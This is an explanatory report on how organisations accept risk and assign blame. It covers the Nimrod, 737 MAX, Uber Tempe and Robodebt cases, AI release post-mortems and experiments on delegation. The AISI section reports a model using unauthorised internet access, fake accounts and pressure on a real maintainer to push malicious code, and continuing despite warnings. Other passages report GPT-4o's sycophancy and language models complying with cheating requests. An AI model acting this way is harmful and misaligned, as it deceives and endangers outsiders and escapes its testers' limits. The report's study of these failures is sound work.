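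BAE initially said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so investigators had to infer the cause from photographs and recording equipment. That uncertainty weakens any claim about exactly how the fire started, but it doesn't explain why so many hazards were still open.

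The government responded by creating a military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be renamed "risk cases" and front-line staff to have a major role in writing them. The Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, requires each entry either to recommend further action or to formally document that the hazard has been accepted and why the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This should make it harder to forget an open hazard, though a careless team could still label it "Tolerable".

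### The 737 MAX and its pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively.

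Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds. But the hazard assessment that Boeing gave the FAA still used 0.6 degrees. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

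Boeing's assessment also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a false activation. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Some people at Boeing therefore had evidence against the assumption years before the aircraft carried passengers.

The FAA had the authority to refuse certification, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives and had a conflict of interest. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the 737 MAX approved the MCAS software without fully understanding it. The engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. The engineer had the authority to approve MCAS, but did not make what ISO would call an informed decision about a particular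 risk.

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee's staff answered that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in under five months, the rules were at fault. Compliance was a poor defence of the decision to accept the risk, because the checks had relied on an outdated description of MCAS and an optimistic assumption about pilots.

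Boeing relied on pilots to counter a false activation of MCAS, but it had removed references to MCAS from their materials, so they did not know they had this role. It also rejected an indicator light for MCAS. One reason was that Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, its customers and pilots.

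### The estimate of further crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the nose kept moving down. The directive did not mention MCAS, though Boeing named the software in a message to airlines a few days later. In December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, an average of one every two or three years if the aircraft stayed in service for 30 to 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

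This is the clearest risk acceptance in the three cases, because the FAA had the power to ground the aircraft and a numerical estimate of the risk, and let it fly. The committee's staff put their account of the decision under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The decision was better justified than the total of 15 suggests, because the estimate covered decades without a repair and Boeing was already working on one. Airlines also had fewer than 400 of the aircraft at the time, so the risk over the next few months was well below the lifetime average.

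The decision still depended on the directive giving pilots enough help in the meantime. The Ethiopian Airlines crash showed that this assumption needed much stronger evidence. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after most other regulators had done so.

Passengers who boarded a 737 MAX in January 2019 could have known about the Lion Air crash, but not about the FAA's estimate, which became public only in December 2019. Some might have chosen another flight if they had known about it. Buying a ticket did not show that they accepted a risk that only the regulator and a few others knew about.

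Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at manufacturers. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certain findings on critical design features. Such a check would have drawn attention to the assumed reaction time of pilots, the weakest part of the MCAS assessment.

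In 2019, the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, in alternate weeks. Those certificates cover whether each finished aircraft is safe to fly, while the 2020 law also covers approval of the design.

The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, which makes it a political source. However, the Inspector General also found, independently of the committee, that Boeing had not documented the change to MCAS for the FAA.

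### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

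| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

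The software had no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Better image recognition would have helped, and so would a simple rule to keep the earlier positions. Uber adopted such a rule after the crash.

Uber had also restricted the car's braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, the software waited one second before acting. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver during that second. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash after the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the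 impact less severe.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes violently for no reason can also cause a crash. But Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. After the crash, Uber solved the interference by changing its radars' frequency.

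Uber knew that people would step into the road. It trained its safety drivers to deal with jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. It also had evidence that drivers did not always pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones, although it rarely checked the videos recorded inside its cars.

Each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and another to make notes on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber moved the notes to a simpler tablet and removed the second person. It called this an operational decision that allowed it to put more cars on the road. From then until the crash about five months later, Uber depended on one person's attention in each car.

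It is hard to identify anyone at Uber who formally accepted these risks. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was supposed to perform a safety manager's duties while running the tests. Uber had a record of its software settings and staffing, but no document listing which departments and staff were responsible for assessing the risk.

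### The company, the state and the driver

Uber restricted the automatic braking and relied on one driver, and so accepted the risk that the driver would look away at the wrong moment. The NTSB considered this risk foreseeable because people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin braking or steering away. Uber had effectively shifted responsibility for preventing a crash to the driver, but did little to check that the driver was paying attention.

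Arizona accepted that companies would test on its roads without showing how they would manage such risks. Companies did not have to apply to test a car with a person inside. Even those testing without a driver only had to send a statement that they met certain conditions, and the state's transport department had no process for checking it. Federal safety reports were voluntary. Arizona did have the power to stop Uber, and its governor suspended the company's tests eight days after the crash.

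The driver knew that Uber banned phone use but was streaming a television show, and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. This was a serious personal failure that put other people at risk. However, the driver had not chosen the braking rules or decided to remove the second person, and could not have known that the software would fail to recognise Herzberg. The driver also did not have the authority to accept the risks in Uber's design.

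The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame, so the order of these findings does not rank people by moral or legal responsibility.

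Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although the driver's conduct warranted some of the blame.

Herzberg was 49 and, according to the local fire service, had no home address. Signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away, though a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which might have affected her judgement. She could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away, but she had no way of knowing that the car had trouble recognising someone in her position or that Uber had restricted its emergency braking.

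She also had no practical way to find out. Arizona had no application that a resident could read, and Uber did not publish its first safety report until November 2018. Even an earlier report would probably not have reached her.

### How a good record became misleading

In each case, people treated earlier success as stronger evidence than it was. The Nimrod had flown for decades, and Uber's cars had covered the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The full loop was 11.2 miles long, so they had driven at most 560,000 miles on it. American roads averaged roughly one death for every 90 million miles driven at the time, about 160 times that distance. Uber's cars could have been far more dangerous than ordinary drivers and still have gone that far without a death.

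Uber's cars had also been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, so a manager could easily have concluded that other drivers were the main problem. Near-miss bias, the tendency to treat a narrow escape as evidence of safety, could make such records even more misleading.

The organisations also changed safeguards without making a new decision about the overall risk. Boeing increased what MCAS could do after assessing a weaker version. Uber removed the second operator from cars whose braking was already restricted. The Ministry of Defence removed a level of supervision while increasing the number of missions its ageing aircraft flew. Each change might have seemed manageable by itself, but someone needed to reassess the safeguards that remained.

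The cases differed in how senior the people blamed were. An investigation can trace a risk to a senior decision without a court holding anyone responsible for it. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people, including two successive heads of defence logistics who oversaw the cuts. US prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The only person convicted over the Tempe crash was the one in the car.

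### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

In 2004 the fire hazard was one of many open entries, and a busy reader might not have known which mattered most. It looks like an obvious warning once an aircraft has burned. Haddon-Cave tried to allow for this by judging people against what might reasonably have been expected of them "at the time", as quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*. The most useful evidence is what people wrote before the accident, such as BAE's list of open hazards or the FAA's estimate between the two 737 MAX crashes. People's memories of what they had understood or intended are less reliable, especially when they face public criticism.

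Investigators also start from disasters, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous a practice is. Suppose 1,000 aircraft fleets have safety cases and four suffer a fatal accident. Investigators find that three of the four had left major hazards open:

| Fleets with major hazards left open (invented) | Accident rate among them | Accident rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 1 in 600 (0.17%) |
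| 750 of 1,000 | 3 in 750 (0.4%) | 1 in 250 (0.4%) |

The four accident reports would be identical whether 400 or 750 fleets had left major hazards open. With 400, those fleets would have been more than four times as likely as the others to have an accident, while with 750, they would have been equally likely.

The faults in the Nimrod's safety case seem to have been common. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally, including a lack of input from operators and audits that checked only the process. Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. This makes the faults more important to fix, but it also means they can't by themselves explain why XV230 caught fire and other aircraft with poor safety cases did not.

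The same problem affects the Uber case. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, and the NTSB examined one driver's behaviour in detail because that driver's car had killed someone. The main fault was in Uber's supervision if most of its 254 drivers also looked away for a third of each trip, but this driver's conduct was more unusual if hardly any did. Uber had cameras in its cars, so reviewing a random sample of videos from uneventful trips before the crash could have helped to show how common this was.

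## Post-mortems of AI releases and automated public decisions

Most AI failures leave no wreckage, and no law requires an outside investigator to find out what went wrong. Unless a government sets up an inquiry, the public depends on what the responsible organisation chooses to publish. OpenAI wrote its own account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each reported on a test that went wrong in July 2026. A Royal Commission that could compel ministers to testify eventually investigated Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme.

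### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

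Before the launch, the company's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time with each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged in this testing, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

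OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' doubts and the favourable numbers. It describes the choice only as "we decided to launch". It doesn't say which person or committee decided, how many testers had doubts, or whether the decision-maker heard from them directly.

The account gives more detail about which concerns could stop a launch. The safety tests that could block one mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) were mainly used to track progress, and the launch process had no test for sycophancy. Whoever made the decision could therefore set aside the testers' unease without breaking a rule or writing down a reason.

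The trial with users was also weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. It then judged the update partly by whether users liked it. A model that has learned to please people will do well in both the ratings and the trial. An average can also hide serious harm. Suppose 10,000 people try an update and 6,000 prefer it, but it encourages ten people in a crisis to do something dangerous. The trial would show a 60% preference, and those ten might be among the 6,000.

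Probably no one at OpenAI made an informed decision to accept the risk of sycophancy. Staff knew about the risk in general and that something about this version bothered the testers, but they don't seem to have connected the two. Users knew even less. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it explained too little about what had changed in its release notes.

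OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call." It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics were good and the only evidence was a tester's impression.

OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is consistent with that promise, but the evidence against that model came from tests. The promise would be harder to keep if a model scored well but a few experienced testers disliked it, as happened in April 2025.

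### A government test that reached outsiders

AISI, a research body within the UK government, tests what attackers could do with the most capable AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which a model took unauthorised action on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

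AISI had deliberately given the model internet access so that it could download tools and work under conditions like those of a skilled human attacker. The model therefore didn't break out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, which Anthropic allows trusted testers to do. Open internet access "was standard for AISI's cyber testing at the time, but is no longer", according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

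The *Incident Report* doesn't name the person who approved these conditions or give their job title. It explains that for earlier generations of models the risk of internet access "was judged to be acceptable", and that AISI "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Thompson criticised the September 11 commission for sentences like these. The admission is still valuable because it shows that someone had accepted a risk for weaker models, apparently with no end date, and that AISI kept relying on that decision for a much stronger one. A rule requiring the risk to be reassessed for each new model would have made someone decide again.

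AISI and Anthropic each relied on the other's safeguards. AISI counted on Anthropic's alignment training (training models to act as their developers intend). It hadn't told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with this training needed such instructions. Anthropic depended on outside testers to contain its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that a company-wide security drive earlier that year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

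AISI thought it had accepted the risk of a model with tools from the internet, and did not anticipate that the model would act against real people. Anthropic has not said which risk it thought it was accepting. Presumably it was the risk that an unfiltered model would do dangerous things inside a test, where they could not hurt anyone.

Simon Willison, a programmer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that models tested in this way attacked real targets. This is easier to see in hindsight, but some of the evidence was available beforehand. Anthropic attributes the incident partly to two tendencies it had already described in the system cards of earlier models: reasoning that justifies what the model is already inclined to do, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. AISI's report doesn't mention whether anyone consulted those system cards before approving the test.

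### What the maintainer knew

The maintainer had no connection with the test and no part in approving it. A stranger submitted code and other accounts pressed the maintainer to accept it, with no sign that this was a government experiment, and the maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". People outside the test had in effect become its last safeguard without knowing it. AISI and GitHub, the website that hosted the project, notified the users the model had dealt with only afterwards.

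AISI detected the incident on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the quick response is little evidence of how long such behaviour could have gone unnoticed.

### Whether an instruction would have been enough

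AISI's researchers tested whether telling the model what was off limits would stop its attack, using simulated tools that could not reach the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's notes from earlier in the task to add up to 16 pieces of information, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

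Järviniemi and colleagues then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. A tester who relied on that instruction alone would accept a failure rate of about 12%, though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. They point out that testers would usually put such a limit in the model's main instructions instead of its notes, where it might work better.

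Newer models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved cautiously because they recognised a test. An official deciding whether to restore internet access should therefore give limited weight to the lower attack rate.

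### New conditions, and who sets them

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring, and it was resuming most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access used to be the default, but staff must now justify it each time. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), also from UK AISI, adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, so the institute no longer relies on the developer's training.

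Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new conditions. Testers should normally allow no internet access, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is off limits and monitor each run live. Anthropic added the condition about solvable tasks because some instructions in AISI's exercise wrongly ruled out the intended solution. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably stop a model that goes too far. Anthropic was preparing separate practices for organisations that already use Mythos 5.

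These conditions should protect outsiders better. They also give a developer more influence over how other organisations test its models, which is awkward when one of the testers is a government body meant to check the developer's work. A regulator could set the conditions instead, but so far regulators have mostly asked questions.

By mid-October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations as soon as that month.

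The US Federal Trade Commission has treated the subject as a consumer protection issue. It reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) and later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. Both inquiries focus on companies. They might establish who at Anthropic agreed to let testers remove the filters, but are less likely to establish who at AISI left internet access on.

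### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, which used a simple rule rather than machine learning to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, if the person didn't supply more detail, spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

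Suppose a worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (These rates are invented.) The worker had no income while on the benefit, so the correct debt is zero. The averaging rule would produce a different result:

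average income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

apparent entitlement = A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50 a fortnight

apparent debt = 13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

The software would have done the sum correctly, so testing it for bugs would not have revealed the fault. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

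The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its *Report* (2023) that lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a briefing that the department thought new legislation would be necessary. The proposal that then went to Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed.

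The Commission concluded that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had changed. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings against him. Cabinet had the authority to refuse the scheme, but its members approved savings of more than A$1 billion without learning of the legal risk.

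The warnings continued in 2017, when a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that cast serious doubt on the method, and officials left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful.

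### What people with a Robodebt bill could find out

The first letters asked people to check their income online. They didn't clearly explain that the department would average the annual figure if people didn't reply, and early versions omitted the dedicated helpline's number. Some people never received the letters because they had moved. Others might have to find payslips from several years before, so in practice they had to show that they didn't owe a debt the department had not established.

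People could appeal, but they needed to know what was wrong with the calculation. They could have learned this from the tribunal's early rulings, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal to a level where decisions were published. One person could win because averaging was unlawful while another received a bill calculated the same way. The Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

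Consequences for officials came slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only two, the former Human Services heads Campbell (12 breaches) and Renée Leon (13). Neither faced a penalty under the code because both had already left the public service. Leon, who led the department when it ended the scheme, disputed the findings.

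The Royal Commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate them. An official inspector found fault with how the anti-corruption commission had handled a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission reversed its decision and opened an investigation.

### Self-reports and the Royal Commission

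| | OpenAI on GPT-4o | AISI and Anthropic on the July 2026 test | Royal Commission on Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon it reported | 8 days after the release began | AISI after 7 days; both in more detail after about three months | Nearly 8 years after the scheme began; 11 months after the Commission did |
| Who chose the evidence | OpenAI | AISI and Anthropic | The Commission, which could compel documents and testimony |
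| Who approved the risk | "We" | Nobody identified | Named ministers and senior officials |

Speed is the clearest advantage of a self-report. OpenAI's account appeared while the new version was still fresh in users' minds, and AISI's let other testers check their own settings within days. The Royal Commission came too late to prevent any of the false debts, though much of that delay came before it started, because the departments had defended the scheme for years. Organisations that don't admit to a failure don't write a post-mortem about it, so the published ones probably come from the more candid organisations, or from failures that were hard to hide.

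A quick search can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three other incidents, in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests by a different partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts with a method chosen partly for speed, and missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. A second search, of 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

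Transcripts give AI investigators an unusually complete record of what a model did. A small group of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts from the July test, including the model's written reasoning, so the October reports examine the model's reasons in great detail. The public still knows little about the reasons of the people in charge, because no comparable public record exists of the meeting or email in which someone approved the test.

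Outside reviewers can narrow this gap if they have enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's staff worked only from the company's own text and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing. For the four incidents with the other partner, Anthropic agreed to much wider access for an initial eight weeks, including access to staff who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of the July test for a separate review.

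All of this depends on the consent of the organisation under review, and Robodebt shows how that can fail. In 2017 the Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to review its debt work and paid it about A$850,000, but PwC never delivered a final report. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, a public watchdog, investigated the same year, but its report did not rule on whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission could demand the 2014 legal advice, the minister's briefing and the Cabinet proposal, and compare them. No self-report in these cases contains a similar comparison.

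Compelling witnesses to testify has drawbacks. Australian law generally prevents prosecutors from using a witness's statements to a Royal Commission against that witness, which encourages candour but makes it harder to punish anyone later. The Robodebt inquiry was also politically convenient for the government that set it up, since its opponents had created the scheme. People who expect to be named in a public report also have good reason to claim they remember little. OpenAI's staff might have written less openly about the testers' doubts if a colleague could have lost a job over them.

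That is a reasonable argument for leaving junior employees out of a self-report, but it doesn't justify hiding the role that had the power to refuse. AISI could publish the job title of whoever last approved open internet access, the date, and the most capable model the approval covered. Other testers could then check whether their own approvals were just as old.

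## Experiments on delegation, near misses and blame

Investigators can establish that nobody took responsibility for a risk, but finding out why is harder because every real case has several possible causes. Experimenters can change one feature of a decision, such as whether somebody else can make it, and see what people do differently. Their studies are somewhat less realistic, since most participants were students or online volunteers playing for small sums.

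### Delegating to another person

People sometimes delegate a decision to avoid making a selfish choice themselves. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with another person or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to choose the agents who gave least.

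Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, attribute this result to diluted responsibility, with the delegator feeling less responsible and the agent feeling that they are only carrying out orders. The search for a generous or stingy agent also closely resembles the "authorizing official shopping" that Carroll described, in which military programs look for an official who will ask for less.

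Bartling and Fischbacher's own experiment measured whom other people blame. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could instead leave the choice to B. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. The table shows the average number of points that players deducted from A and B after an unfair split.

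| How the unfair split came about | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A left the choice to a die with a 40% chance of an unfair result | 2.98 | 0.68 |

By delegating to B, A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment. Participants seemed to expect this, since 56% of A players delegated when punishment was possible and 17% did when it was not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. In a version with ten rounds, A players delegated more often as they gained experience, and the other players did not learn to punish them more for it.

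When punishment was possible, groups ended up with the unfair split 39% of the time if A could delegate and 38% if A could not, so delegation left the people who lost money no better off. With only 36 and 32 groups, a modest difference could have gone undetected, but in this experiment delegation mainly changed who took the blame.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to calculate how much responsibility a person who delegates should keep. It depends on how far delegating raised the probability of the bad outcome:

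delegator's share = (probability after delegating − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

Suppose hospital staff think there is a 50% chance that a risky AI tool will go live. The medical director hands the decision to a manager who approves 60% of such tools, and the manager approves this one. The director's share of responsibility is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20%, and the manager's is 80%. If the director instead picks a manager who approves 90%, the director's share is 80% and the manager's is 20%. This measure predicted punishment in the experiment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. But observers can apply it only if they know how often each official refuses, and few organisations publish those rates.

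### Blame for people with little choice

B could freely choose the fair split, and gained from the unfair one. The clinicians in the allergy example had much less choice, so the experiment doesn't show that people would blame them as readily as B. An experiment by Lucas Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, is closer to the clinicians' situation. A player could keep $10 that would otherwise go to a recipient, or take the $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. The recipient got nothing either way, and the intermediary could do nothing about it. Observers still punished the player less for taking the money through the intermediary.

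Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested something close to Elish's moral crumple zone by asking people to judge crashes in which a human driver and an automated car shared control. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the car.

These results suggest that avoiding blame could be a reason to put a human reviewer after an AI system. In Zurich, A kept most of the blame after delegating to a die, but lost most of it after delegating to a person. A manager who lets software alone reject benefit claims might keep more of the blame than one who adds a clerk to approve each rejection, even if the clerk has no time to read the files. The clerk would then do more to protect the manager from blame than to protect claimants from wrongful rejections. A die is a poor stand-in for AI, though, and people may be more willing to blame software that seems to make judgements.

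In a more recent experiment, Szymczak (2026) had agents work for a fixed wage and decide whether to transfer resources to or from a third party. On average the agents took from the third party, and those with more generous dispositions gave no more than others. However, the terms of their contracts affected their decisions, even though nobody could enforce those terms. The conditions in an acceptance record might therefore have some influence on an operator's staff even without inspection, but relying on this would be unwise when patients could get hurt.

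### Delegating to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked at how people instruct machines. In the first of their main studies, 597 people in the US saw ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a simple program to do it. A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same results:

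| How people gave the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated most when they could ask for profit without specifying how to get it. The pattern held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, and when they changed the labels on the dial people used to make the request. These checks matter because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so choosing even the setting next to it counted as cheating.

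An executive who tells a team to "cut the claims backlog" with AI gives an instruction much like a setting on the dial. Requiring the acceptance record to describe the harm is closer to the second row of the table, since the executive would have to write that the tool may wrongly flag 1 in 50 honest claimants. The experiment suggests that some people would be less willing to approve the tool if they had to write that sentence. This extrapolates from an experiment on lying about dice, but the requirement would be easy to try.

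Two further studies compared human agents with four language models. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder to be honest.

The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so their rates are a poor guide to current models. The results for human agents will date more slowly. An organisation that replaces staff with software agents loses people who might have refused, even if nobody had listed their refusal as a safeguard.

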